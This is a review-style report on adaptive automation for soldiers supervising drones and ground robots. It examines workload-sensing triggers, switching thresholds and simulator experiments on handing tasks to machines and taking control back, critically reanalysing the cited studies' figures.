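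Combining measures of overload is meant to make up for the faults of each. Jo and colleagues average an estimate from sensors with the operator's answers to a questionnaire, because sensors can break and people can exaggerate to get less work. But the two sources count equally, so a broken sensor still supplies half of the result, and the average doesn't show which source is wrong.

Of the four basic kinds of trigger, only critical events can easily take account of the robots' surroundings. The others concern the operator, so a trigger based on them alone would hand over a vehicle in thick smoke as readily as one on a clear road. A better trigger for the sergeant would combine a measure of her workload with events that block a handover, such as the loss of the drone's video.

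### One measuring system, step by step

Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, built a system that combines bodily signals, speech and a model of the tasks. They tried it on people supervising a simulated aircraft, who had to steer, watch gauges, manage fuel and answer the radio at separate screens that they walked between. It works as follows:

1. A chest strap records heart rate, the variation in time between heartbeats, breathing rate and posture. A microphone records background noise and the speed, loudness and pitch of the person's speech.
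2. Software summarises the last 30 seconds of each signal by its average, its variability and how it is changing.
3. It adds information from a workload model about the tasks the person is doing.
4. Separate neural networks estimate five kinds of load (cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical) every five seconds.
5. The software adds the five estimates together and uses thresholds to classify the total as underload, normal load or overload.
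6. Another network uses the last three sets of estimates to predict the person's performance one minute ahead.
7. If the last three totals all show overload, or if predicted performance falls below 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, the machine takes over every task the person isn't currently doing.
8. If the last three totals all show underload, or if predicted performance rises above 0.85, the person gets all the tasks back.

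These steps take time. If 15 seconds of heavy work are enough for the 30-second summary to show overload, waiting for three overload results in a row adds another 10 seconds. A vehicle driving at 20 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in those 25 seconds, although the performance forecast might react sooner.

The system also has to identify what the person is doing. It treats her as working on whatever she last touched, plus the nearest other task. That is reasonable for someone at a joystick, but less so for the sergeant, who touches nothing while she watches the road for mines.

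The last two steps can contradict each other. Someone who is bored and doing badly could have three totals in the underload range and a predicted performance below 0.70. The system would then have to both return all the tasks and take them away. Heard and colleagues don't explain which rule takes precedence.

### How one number can choose the wrong help

Heard and colleagues give the example of someone passing on vital information by voice while alarms sound, which overloads her speech and hearing. A system that detects only that she is overloaded may automate another task, leaving her still talking while the alarms sound. If the system also identifies which kind of load is high, it can replace the alarms with a light or a vibration. For the sergeant reading out a grid reference when a vehicle stops at a ditch, a silent message on her screen might help more than automating the drone.

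Adding up the five estimates can also hide an overload. In this system the total can reach 62, but hearing and speech contribute at most 4 points each. People under normal load averaged 28.7 in total, including 2.3 for hearing and 0.8 for speech. If hearing and speech both rose to their maximum and nothing else changed, the person could be unable to hear or say anything more, but the total would be only about 33.5. That is still much closer to the normal average than to the average of 44.0 in the overload sessions.

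SAHRTA uses the separate estimates to choose how to communicate. It can delay a sound by five seconds while someone is talking, switch to a visual signal, or let the person answer by voice instead of with a mouse. But it decides whether to automate based on the total and the performance forecast, and it then automates every unattended task at once. In an ambush, that would include driving through smoke, though it would be safer to automate only the tasks the machine still does well.

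### Accuracy across people and tasks

*REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest recent tests of workload sensing. It covers 83 people doing a memory test, driving in a simulator and playing two video games. Software trained to distinguish easy from hard versions of a task was right about 75 percent of the time for people it had not trained on.

That would produce many unnecessary handovers. Suppose the sergeant is overloaded for ten minutes in every 100, and the software is right 75 percent of the time whether she is overloaded or not. It would detect 7.5 of the ten minutes but also report overload during 22.5 of the other 90, so three-quarters of its reports would be false.

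Eye tracking was the most useful signal. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 by itself, compared with 0.74 for facial movements and 0.62 for bodily signals such as heartbeat, breathing and sweat. All of them together reached 0.87. However, one eye measure, pupil size, was informative in the memory test but unreliable in driving. Collecting data for longer also helped. One type of model improved from 0.74 with five seconds of data to 0.82 with 90 seconds, but that may be too long to wait in an ambush.

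More seriously, the software's performance collapsed in some cases when Oppelt and colleagues tested it on a task they had left out of its training. Workload sensing is therefore also vulnerable to distribution shift. An ambush may be new both to the software that drives the vehicle and to the software that decides whether the sergeant needs help.

Accuracy also varies widely between people. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) tested a model that detects effort from wearable sensor signals, using data from 21 people and testing it on each person after training it on the other 20. Its accuracy averaged 72 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but ranged from 35 to 99 percent across individuals. An army that issued such a device would have to check it on each soldier, and probably on each job.

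Estimating one kind of load at a time is harder still. In *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems*, Fortune, Adams and Heard (2025) tested the speech part of this approach by comparing the software's estimates with labels from a model of how much each person should have been talking. The correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.09 for people in the training data and 0.08 for new people. It was 0.04 when they trained the software on people supervising machines and tested it on people working beside a robot.

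Fortune and colleagues partly blame the labels. The labels came from a model in which people answered the radio on cue, but some people answered late or missed the call. When the researchers kept only the moments when the labels and the recordings agreed on whether someone was speaking, the typical error for new people fell from 330 percent of the average label to 25 percent. The true error probably lies between those figures, because this filter also removes some of the software's mistakes. Late and missed answers are most likely during overload, so the labels are probably least accurate in the periods that matter most for a trigger.

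Load estimates from brain recordings may improve faster. *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs* (2026) reports that LaBraM, a large model pretrained on brain signals, outperformed other current methods at estimating load across different people. Better software would help with differences between brains, but a soldier's movements also distort the recording.

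### Movement, heat and fear

Heart measures can miss differences in workload even when the operator is sitting at a desk. In *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaisance Mission* (Chen, Drexler and colleagues, 2008), 64 students and military cadets operated a simulated ground robot. They rated their workload higher when they had to steer the robot themselves and when no software helped them find targets, but a measure of arousal calculated from their heartbeats showed no significant difference. Chen and colleagues suspect that averaging the measure over missions of up to 20 minutes hid short peaks. That is plausible, and a trigger for shifting control needs to detect those peaks.

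Outdoors, the signals can change for reasons other than mental workload. Running, heat and fear all raise the heart rate. Fear widens the pupils, as does moving into the dark. Heat causes sweating, which changes the skin's electrical conductance, and a clenched jaw produces electrical activity that can mask the much weaker signals from the brain. Oppelt and colleagues name movement and emotion as possible sources of error. Measuring physical load separately, as SAHRTA does, should help identify a soldier who is simply running, but SAHRTA has no separate estimate for fear.

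The experiments described here took place in offices, laboratories and simulators, so they can't show how large these errors are in someone who thinks she is about to be killed. Even the workload readings from an outdoor exercise with about 100 robots came from people whose lives were not in danger.

My guess would be no better than anyone else's on the size of the effect, but its direction is fairly clear.

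A trigger based on heart rate will partly detect danger instead of overload. It would tend to take control of the vehicles from the sergeant whenever someone shot at her, even if she was coping, which is also when the vehicles are most likely to be in unfamiliar conditions.

### Stopping control from flipping back and forth

If help starts and ends at the same workload level, control can switch back and forth repeatedly, even when workload is measured perfectly. Suppose the threshold is 70 percent and the sergeant reaches 75. One vehicle starts to drive itself, which lowers her workload to 60 percent. That is below the threshold, so she gets the vehicle back and her workload returns to 75. With a new estimate every five seconds, she could lose and regain control of the vehicle six times a minute.

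The usual solution is to end help at a lower level than the one that starts it, much as a thermostat does. For this to work, the gap must be larger than the relief that the help provides:

starting threshold − ending threshold > relief

If help starts at 70 and ends at 50, the gap of 20 points is larger than the 15 points by which help lowers the sergeant's workload. She gets the vehicle back when her workload with help drops below 50, so it will be below 65 once she is driving again, at least five points short of triggering another handover. If help ended at 60, she could get the vehicle back at 59 and go straight up to 74, which would trigger another handover immediately.

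A wide gap between the thresholds for starting and ending help, though, can leave the machine in control after the soldier could take over again. If the sergeant's workload would settle at 68 while she controlled the vehicle, it would be below the threshold for starting help, so by that standard she could manage. But her workload with help is 53, still above the threshold for ending it, so the machine keeps control indefinitely and she gradually loses track of what the vehicle is doing.

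A minimum holding time keeps control where it is for, say, ten seconds after each switch, so a brief pause on the radio doesn't return a vehicle to someone who is about to be busy again. The gap between thresholds is still needed, because with a single threshold control would still switch every ten seconds or so.

SAHRTA uses a version of both methods, since it has two performance levels and requires three estimates in a row. Heard and colleagues warn of a "yo-yo effect", in which frequent switching raises workload because the person has to keep checking the state of each task. Reacting too slowly is also harmful, because if the system reassessed workload only every five minutes, someone could stay overloaded for that long.

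Rusnock compared these rules in her simulation, where the automation could take over spotting changes on a map. The choice of starting threshold mattered at only one point. In a scenario with medium workload, the average load was 14.3 without automation, 11.7 with a threshold of 24 and 13.7 with a threshold of 25. Raising the threshold from 24 to 25 lost most of the benefit, whereas raising it from 10 to 20 made almost no difference. A designer who tested only a few values could easily miss this jump.

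Holding times reduced workload more than lower ending thresholds did. In the same scenario, a minimum holding time of one second reduced the load to 8.9, ten seconds to 6.2 and 30 seconds to 5.0, so extending the hold beyond ten seconds added little. Lowering the ending threshold from 24 to 5 reduced the load only from 11.6 to 9.7. However, with long holding times the simulated operator spent less time watching the map and noticed fewer changes. Lower ending thresholds preserved more of this awareness. Rusnock left combining the two rules to future work. Her model omitted fatigue, skill, emotional stress and heat, so ten seconds is only a starting point for experiments with soldiers.

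A holding time should apply only to changes in the soldier's workload. If a vehicle enters smoke two seconds after a handover, a strict ten-second rule would keep it driving for another eight seconds. The vehicle must be able to slow down or stop during that time, even if returning control abruptly would be worse.

### When to end the help

A lower reading doesn't always mean that the soldier has recovered. In Rowan's experiments, some workload remained after a task was transferred. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect when the number of drones changed. In two online studies, a total of 34 people watched seven-second clips of drones flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and afterwards participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

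In the first study, with 16 people, the number of drones stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. After a cut of two drones, people tended to rate their workload as high as, or higher than, when they had already been watching the smaller number. After an increase of two, they tended to rate it the same as, or lower than, when they had already been watching the larger number. The second study, with 18 people, used changes of four or more. The workload left over from the larger number of drones was less clear after cuts of four and absent after larger cuts. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people start afresh.

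A simpler explanation may be that people base each rating partly on the last one. After giving a difficult clip a 6, they might give a slightly easier one a 6 as well, and after an easy clip they might rate a slightly harder one too low. That would produce both results for small changes, and the effect would fade when the difference between clips was obvious. The changes of two had little effect on how accurately people named the colour, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits lingering strain. The paper reports no significance tests for the differences in workload.

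If the effect is real, it matters both when the system takes robots away and when it returns them. Taking one or two robots from an overloaded sergeant may bring little relief at first, so it might be better to take several at once. After her workload falls, the system should wait a while and then return the robots one at a time. Returning them all at once, as SAHRTA does with its tasks, risks the kind of sudden increase that some of Hunt's participants described as stressful.

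But the participants only had to notice a missing drone, which software could often report automatically. They didn't have to choose a route, answer a radio or work out why a vehicle had stopped. Each clip lasted seven seconds, so the studies can't show whether leftover workload fades in ten seconds or ten minutes. A designer would need to know that to set the holding time.

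## Simulator experiments on handing tasks to the machine

Thresholds and holding times are worth setting only if handing over a task helps. In simulators, researchers give people the same mission with and without a machine's help and count what they miss. These experiments mostly find that the help works. They are much less clear about whether it has to come at the right moment, which is the main argument for shifting control during a mission instead of automating the task from the start.

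### One person, a drone, a ground robot and a radio

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, came close to reproducing the sergeant's normal workload. Their simulator, Robotic NCO, gave one person four jobs on one screen for five minutes:

- **Drone:** Twenty possible targets appeared as it flew. The person had to zoom in on each and identify it within six seconds, or it vanished.
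- **Ground robot:** It stopped seven times, at obstacles or places of interest, and stayed there until the person told it to continue or take another route.
- **Radio:** Twenty call signs came over the radio, and the person had to acknowledge only her own. She also had to answer questions such as whether there were enemy troops in a certain sector.
- **Map:** Eight times, the icon of a target she had already identified jumped to a new place. She had to press a key if she noticed.

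In a preliminary study without automation, 16 people noticed 35 percent of the map changes that happened while they were working on the drone, but only 13 percent of those that happened as the ground robot stopped and its status bar began to flash. An alert from one robot can therefore make an operator miss something more important elsewhere.

In the main experiment, 16 young adults each completed 12 missions, four in each of three conditions. In the manual condition, they did everything themselves. In the fixed condition, software took over identifying the drone's targets halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over at the same point only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes. Once the software took over, it stayed on until the mission ended.

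The workload ratings below cover whole missions, and the other figures cover the second half.

| Measure | Manual | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to acknowledge a call sign | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Rated workload, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

People noticed 90 percent more map changes with fixed automation than with none, and 35 percent more with adaptive automation than with fixed. The paper gives the second gain as 54 percent in one place and 34 percent in another, but only the lower figure fits its own accuracies. In each condition, each person faced a total of 16 map changes in the second halves of four missions. On average, people noticed 3.6 of them without automation, 6.9 with fixed automation and 9.2 with adaptive automation.

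People were failing at the map task, but the software took over a different job, which left them more attention for the map. This supports the idea that relieving an overloaded soldier of her other work can be better than taking over the task she is struggling with.

### Two nearly identical treatments

The gap between fixed and adaptive help is much harder to interpret. The software withheld help in only four of the 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, people got the same help at the same point as in the fixed condition, yet they noticed more changes, answered the radio faster and felt less busy.

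The four unaided missions can't account for this. If people had noticed every change in the second halves of those four missions, and done as well in the other 60 as they did with fixed help, the average would have been (4 × 100 + 60 × 42.9)/64, or 46.5 percent, far below 57.8. Parasuraman and colleagues also got the same statistical results when they left out the people who had gone without help.

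The researchers credit the advantage to adaptive automation responding to each individual and helping only when that person needs it. As evidence, they cite a set of low-load missions in which three people did well enough to go without help and 13 received it. The three had noticed more changes in the first half, but the two groups were level in the second. This suggests that the software brought the weaker performers up to the standard of the stronger ones, although three people is a very small comparison group. Fixed automation would also have given those 13 people the same help, so the comparison doesn't explain why adaptive help worked better.

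The paper gives no other explanation. If the two conditions were equivalent, a difference this large would occur less than 2 percent of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely but possible, particularly in a paper that makes many comparisons. People may also have behaved differently if they realised that the help depended on their performance, but the paper doesn't report whether they knew.

The 50 percent threshold made the overlap likely because it was above the average accuracy in every condition of the preliminary study, where averages ranged from 9 to 44 percent. Four events also make a crude test, since the only possible scores are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, and one lucky glance could decide whether someone got help.

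Parasuraman and colleagues also predicted that adaptive help would be most valuable under high load, but they found no significant evidence of this. The high-load missions may not have been hard enough. The person's own call sign made up 16 of the 20 call signs in low-load missions but only four in high-load missions, so people had to listen more carefully but answer less often. They noticed 27 percent of map changes under high load, compared with 36 percent under low load, but they didn't rate their workload significantly higher.

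The experiment is therefore good evidence that automating target recognition helps a busy operator, but it provides very little evidence about whether the automation should start only after her performance drops.

### Does the moment matter?

To show whether timing matters, an experiment has to compare well-timed help with similar help given at other times. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes one such test, which Hilburn and colleagues ran with military air traffic controllers in 1997. The controllers had software that worked out the best descent path for each aircraft. Pupil and heartbeat measurements suggested that their workload was lower when the software came on only in heavy traffic than when it came on only in light traffic or stayed on all the time.

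The comparison with constant help is surprising, because software that is always on also helps in heavy traffic. Perhaps checking its advice is also work, and controllers don't need the help in quiet periods. The trigger in this experiment was the amount of traffic, which a computer can count, so nobody had to infer the controller's state of mind.

Wilson and Russell (2007) tested a trigger that depended on the operator's state in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*. They trained neural networks to distinguish high from low workload using signals from the body while people did a simulated drone task. People performed better when they got help when the networks detected high workload than when they got no help or got it at random times. The gain was larger when the researchers set the criteria for giving help for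 each individual rather than basing them on the whole group.

Unlike the Robotic NCO experiment, this study included a comparison with random help, so it is better evidence that timing matters. Doubts remain about using such signals outdoors.

Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) got a less encouraging result in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*. They suspected that apparent gains from adaptive automation might come from the change itself, which could make people pay attention. They compared a group whose level of automation changed with each person's performance with a group whose level changed as time passed. The groups did not perform significantly differently, although the level changed significantly more often in the performance-based group.

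This doesn't prove that a clock is as good as a performance trigger, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. The unequal number of changes also makes the comparison harder to interpret, since frequent switching itself impairs performance. Ruff and colleagues recommended repeating the test with yoked pairs, in which each person whose performance triggers the changes has a partner who receives the same changes at the same moments, regardless of the partner's own performance. If the first person still does better, the reason must be that the changes were timed to that person's performance.

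If change does make people more alert, it would help on a long, dull patrol but do little for a sergeant in an ambush, who is already paying attention to too many things.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined studies from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. She also found risks when performance triggered the switching and people couldn't see why it was happening, or when the switching came at a bad time. To show that good timing helped, however, the combined studies would need to have compared well-timed help with badly timed help, not just with no help.

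### Handing over the right task

The choice of task matters as well as the timing, because the machine has to take over something that relieves the part of the operator that is overloaded. *What to Automate* (Taylor, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 60 students who each operated one simulated ground robot. The students steered it along a set route with a joystick, clicked on armed enemies in its video, and watched a separate map for icons that appeared, vanished or moved. The map was the hardest part. In busy periods it changed ten times a minute instead of four, and each change affected one of about 24 icons instead of three of about eight.

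The strain was therefore mainly on the students' eyes. To help, the simulator played a sound for 31 of them when the map changed, though the sound didn't indicate what had changed. The other 29 had a robot that drove itself.

Students correctly identified 64 percent of the map changes with the sound on and 44 percent with it off. Self-driving raised the figure only from 44 to 48 percent, even though, unlike the sound, it removed a whole task. Driving had mostly occupied the students' hands, and they still had to find the changes by looking.

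In the Robotic NCO experiment, by contrast, removing a different task helped a great deal, because that task was identifying targets by sight and people could look at the map again once they no longer had to do it. Which task the machine takes over matters more than how many it takes over. If the sergeant is missing things on her screens, software that checks the drone's video should help her more than software that steers a vehicle. If she is overloaded because three people are talking to her, neither will help much.

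Students who had the sound reported more time pressure than those with self-driving (65 out of 100 compared with 51) and more effort (74 compared with 62). Their heartbeats also suggested higher workload. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the sound made students aware of changes they had missed, so they tried harder, and that self-driving left students disengaged. A designer who looked only at workload would therefore choose self-driving, which helped less, and a useful alert might set off a trigger based on strain even when the person was not overloaded.

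Taylor and colleagues also compared constant help with adaptive help. Students identified 52 percent of the map changes with constant help and 46 percent with adaptive help, but they were better at spotting enemies with adaptive help, at 75 percent compared with 71 percent.

The adaptive help, though, switched on or off three minutes after each change in demand, to imitate the time a system needs to detect overload. Busy and quiet periods mostly lasted six minutes each, so the help was on for exactly half of both the busy and the quiet minutes. In effect, the adaptive condition provided half as much help, without regard to demand.

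This casts doubt on Taylor and colleagues' conclusion that their heartbeat data strongly support matching the type of help to the type of demand. In those data, adaptive help lowered workload for students with the sound and raised it for students with self-driving. But the sound seems to make people work harder and self-driving seems to let them relax, so halving the amount of each would produce the same pattern. The finding that the sound helps more than self-driving doesn't have this problem.

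The schedule also shows how much a slow trigger wastes. If a busy period lasts T seconds and help arrives after d seconds, the help covers this share of the busy period:

share covered = (T − d)/T

If help takes three minutes to start and the busy period lasts six, the soldier has help for half of it. If the trigger takes 25 seconds, as it might with the heartbeat and speech sensors described earlier, and an ambush lasts a minute, she has help for 58 percent of it. If the worst of the ambush is over in 25 seconds, she gets no help during that part.

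### Who makes the decision

An operator who decides for herself when to hand over a task avoids the delay of detection, because she already knows when three people are talking to her and the system doesn't have to infer it from her heart rate. However, deciding takes attention. A system that decides for her spares her that work but is less predictable, and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that people who are proud of their skill at the controls may not accept it.

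*Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger* (Miller, 2013), an Air Force thesis, describes a simulator experiment in which one person supervised several drones. Software adjusted how much it helped with analysing images based on how well the person was doing at several tasks. One version of the trigger for these changes treated all the tasks equally, and the other gave more weight to the important ones. Performance was statistically similar with both versions, but people with the weighted version were significantly less surprised by what the automation did. They also tended to find that its changes matched how they were actually doing.

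Reducing surprise is useful even if scores don't improve, because it should make mode errors less likely. Miller also describes earlier experiments in which Calhoun and colleagues used different performance thresholds for raising and lowering the level of automation. This helped keep the software at lower levels, where people are less likely to become complacent.

The best-known experiments on operator choice use RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of robots. The operator can direct robots individually or call a play that several robots carry out together. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo consider the results preliminary evidence that delegating in this way can improve performance. They add that nobody yet knew whether it would still help under high workload and stress, the conditions this report is concerned with.

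Some invented figures show why it might not. Suppose the sergeant takes six seconds to choose and call a play, which then saves her ten seconds of work every minute. She recovers the time after 36 seconds, so the play is clearly worth calling on a long drive. In an ambush, she has to ignore something else for those six seconds, while a vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour travels another 33 metres. She may reasonably keep deciding that she is too busy to ask for help.

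Having a choice doesn't always improve results, either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much information an automated system gave about itself. Participants who could choose used the automation no more accurately than those with a fixed setting. Because the choice was about information rather than control, this is only indirect evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that operators always know which setting will serve them best.

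None of these experiments directly compares letting the operator decide when to hand over tasks with letting the system decide. Miller and Ruff and colleagues compared adaptive triggers, and the RoboFlag experiments concerned ways for the operator to delegate. A fair comparison would give both groups the same help and overload, and vary only whether the operator or the system switched the help on.

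A possible middle course is for the system to consult the operator before taking over. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that early adaptive systems either request permission or announce that they will take over unless the operator objects. They would let certain responses that protect the crew start without permission. Both kinds of message still leave a problem when the operator is too overloaded to respond, because a system that needs permission can't take over and one that needs only the absence of an objection goes ahead unchecked.

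The operator can also decide when automation should take over before the mission, while she has attention to spare. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate lets US Army helicopter crews specify the conditions under which automation will take over particular tasks. It passed tests in simulators and in flight, according to the same three researchers. The sergeant might set a vehicle in advance to drive itself if she hasn't responded to it for ten seconds and its cameras have a clear view of the road. If the view is blocked, the vehicle would slow down and alert another soldier.

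Such a rule requires no effort from her during the ambush and shouldn't surprise her, because she chose it. It can also account for both her workload and the machine's limits. But like any plan, it covers only situations she has thought of, and the rule about the cameras works only if the software can detect when its view is poor.

*Best of Both Worlds Design and Evaluation of an Adaptive Delegation Interface*, by de Visser, Kidwell and colleagues, describes an interface for drone operators that combines delegation with adaptive automation. With such an interface, the sergeant could call plays when she had time, and the rules she set before the mission could take over when she didn't.

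### An AI system that recommends a takeover

In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) used a fighter simulator they built, STAR-SKY, to test the version of task handover in which the machine recommends and the human decides. The participant flies a Rafale jet, strikes ground targets, refuels in the air, avoids missiles and no-fly zones, answers the radio and uses information from a drone.

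The experiment compared three modes. In the reference mode, the pilot flew without assistance. In the mode called manual, the pilot could switch on an autopilot for height and heading. In the dynamic mode, an AI system recommended taking over height and heading, or flying to the next goal, and the pilot could accept or refuse.

| Measure | Reference | Manual, with autopilot | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
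| Performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Strikes missed | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Rated workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness, out of 5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that more autonomy improves performance and reduces mental load. All the results in the table support this conclusion. The rise in alertness is interesting because people often become less alert when they hand work to a machine.

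However, the paper gives neither the number of participants nor any test of statistical significance. Most of the averages are exact eighths, such as 14.37 for 14.375, which suggests that four pilots flew each mode twice. Three targets in each of those eight flights would make 24 strikes per mode, and 8, 3 and 2 misses would give exactly the published percentages. If this inference is right, pilots missed only one fewer strike in the dynamic mode than with the ordinary autopilot.

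The order of the flights is a bigger problem. Participants flew the reference mode, then manual, then dynamic, and then repeated all three in the same order. The mission stayed the same apart from details such as call signs, radio frequencies and map coordinates. The dynamic flight came last in each set of three, when participants knew the mission best, so this structure only partly manages the effects of learning, although Paul and colleagues say that it does manage them.

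Practice alone could produce the reported performance. Suppose the mode made no difference, and a participant scored 40, 72, 85, 88, 90 and 92 percent on the six flights simply by getting used to the mission. The modes would then average as follows:

- Reference, flights one and four: (40 + 88)/2 = 64 percent
- Manual, flights two and five: (72 + 90)/2 = 81 percent
- Dynamic, flights three and six: (85 + 92)/2 = 88.5 percent

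These invented scores nearly match the real averages and follow an ordinary learning curve, with a big improvement after the first flight and small ones afterwards. The participants had only 20 minutes of training, so a poor first flight is plausible. Falling workload and fewer missed strikes would also be normal for people repeating a mission.

Scores from the individual flights could help show whether the AI system or practice produced the gain. The fourth flight was unassisted and came straight after the first dynamic one. If scores fell on that flight despite the extra practice, the AI system was probably helping, but if they kept rising, practice would explain most of the gain. A larger experiment could avoid the problem by giving different pilots the modes in different orders, as the Robotic NCO experiment did. STAR-SKY is a promising place to run such experiments, but its first results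 can't show whether an AI system that recommends a takeover is better than a switch for the autopilot.

### What simulators leave out

In these experiments, the extra load on the person did not make the machine's job harder. The Robotic NCO missions became harder because the radio carried more of other people's call signs, which did not make the drone's targets harder to identify. The students' map filled with icons, but the robot drove along the same planned route. Neither paper describes any mistakes by the aid. Both experiments put overloaded people in situations that were routine for the machine, where even a simple comparison of error rates favours a handover.

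A simulator can also score people against known right answers. In the Robotic NCO experiment, the computer could count the map changes a person missed because it had moved the icons itself. On a real road, no computer has a record of which patch of disturbed earth the sergeant failed to see. Software that could detect the patch could simply alert her to it. An army could plant false events to test her attention, but Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that this might give soldiers another task. They suggest measuring her performance on something she already does, such as answering the radio. They also note that performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change, which may be too slow for a real mission.

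The participants also differed from soldiers in the field. Taylor and colleagues accepted only students with no military experience, and the participants in both their study and the Robotic NCO study were young adults sitting safely at a desk. Trained soldiers would probably manage the radio and map better, so they might need help less often. But they would also be tired, frightened and in a noisy, moving vehicle. The sound that worked well in a quiet laboratory might go unheard in an armoured vehicle or give away a patrol trying to stay silent.

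People in simulator experiments also have little to do besides the simulation. Parasuraman and colleagues cite studies for the Army that found soldiers' main duties severely limit their ability to supervise even one robot. In one of those studies, people found fewer targets with three robots than with one, and were less likely to finish the mission in time. A sergeant who is also responsible for the lives of the people in her vehicle may have less attention to give the robots than any student in a simulator did.

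In the Robotic NCO experiment, the software helped for about two and a half minutes, until the mission ended. People therefore had little time to lose track of what it was doing, and they never had to take the job back from it during the mission.

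## Experiments on taking control back

To study handbacks, researchers let people get used to a machine doing part of their job, then make the machine fail or ask them to take over. Most of these experiments find some form of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people do worse than if they had been doing the task all along. How much worse they do, and for how long, determines whether the sergeant can rescue a vehicle that has driven itself into smoke.

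### Why people fall out of the loop

The problem has at least four causes. A sergeant who watches a machine that nearly always works gradually stops checking it. She also takes in information passively, because she can watch a vehicle follow a route without comparing the tracks or remembering why she rejected one, which she would have to do if she chose the route herself. She loses feedback, because she can't feel the wheels slip on a vehicle 300 metres away. Her skill also fades if the machine does the job for months.

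In 1995, Endsley and Kiris looked for these effects in a navigation task that people did with an expert system, software that recommends decisions from stored rules. After the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought that passive processing was the most likely reason for the low awareness, and that how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

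Laboratory experiments reveal little about skill loss. They last minutes or hours, and most participants are students who have just learned the task and have no long-practised skill to lose. A soldier whose vehicles have driven themselves for a whole deployment might find it harder to take back control than these students did.

### Does more automation make recovery harder?

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people worked on a simulated control task with automation that varied in level and sometimes failed. While the automation worked, people benefited most when it carried out the actions, but they recovered less well from its failures than people who had been carrying out the actions themselves. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and raised situation awareness but barely improved performance.

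Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 56 engineering students on a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some students diagnosed and managed faults by hand, while the others had one of three aids. The first aid only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third, the most automated, also carried out those actions once the student agreed. All three aids improved performance and reduced workload. When the students had to return to manual work, only those who had used the most automated aid had trouble.

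However, students trusted the software too readily with all three aids. So if the sergeant carries out the actions herself, she may stay able to take over but be no better at noticing when the machine is wrong.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a general version of this pattern. They call it the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation (DOA) helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails. The degree rises when a machine does more of a stage or takes over a later one. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments. It used rank correlations, where +1 means a measure rose with every increase in automation and −1 means it fell with every increase.

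| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These correlations show how consistently recovery got worse with more automation, but not how many seconds or errors the extra automation added. More automation made recovery worse in five of the nine experiments on breakdowns, but not in the other four.

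The meta-analysis also found that the harm was greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Among six experiments that included this change, the correlation with recovery was −0.90. This suggests letting software analyse the drone's video while the sergeant keeps choosing the route. But the individual results imply that only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and both came from Manzey's group, so the correlation is much less reliable than it looks. In the experiment with 30 people, by contrast, automating the choice raised their awareness.

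Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, dispute the whole pattern. In a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, expert operators followed test procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Crews with more support handled a faulty valve no worse than crews with less, and by one measure their situation awareness was better.

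Wickens and colleagues reply that the valve failed, not the software helping the crew. They also object that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than what the readings were. They say the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, but accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies to real workplaces.

Their point about the valve seems right to me, in the sense that any reader can check it against the sergeant's case.

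If a drone's engine fails while its software keeps working, more automation may well help the soldier. But when a vehicle can't interpret smoke, the automation itself has failed, so the lumberjack effect should apply.

One of the conflicting results suggests why experiments disagree. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Lorenz and others in which people recovered better with the most automated aid, apparently because they spent more time checking its diagnoses. The result is hard to interpret because the groups faced different time pressure. If that explanation is right, though, automation does less harm to people who use the time it frees to watch the machine. An overloaded soldier would not get this benefit, because she hands over a task to attend to something else.

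### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

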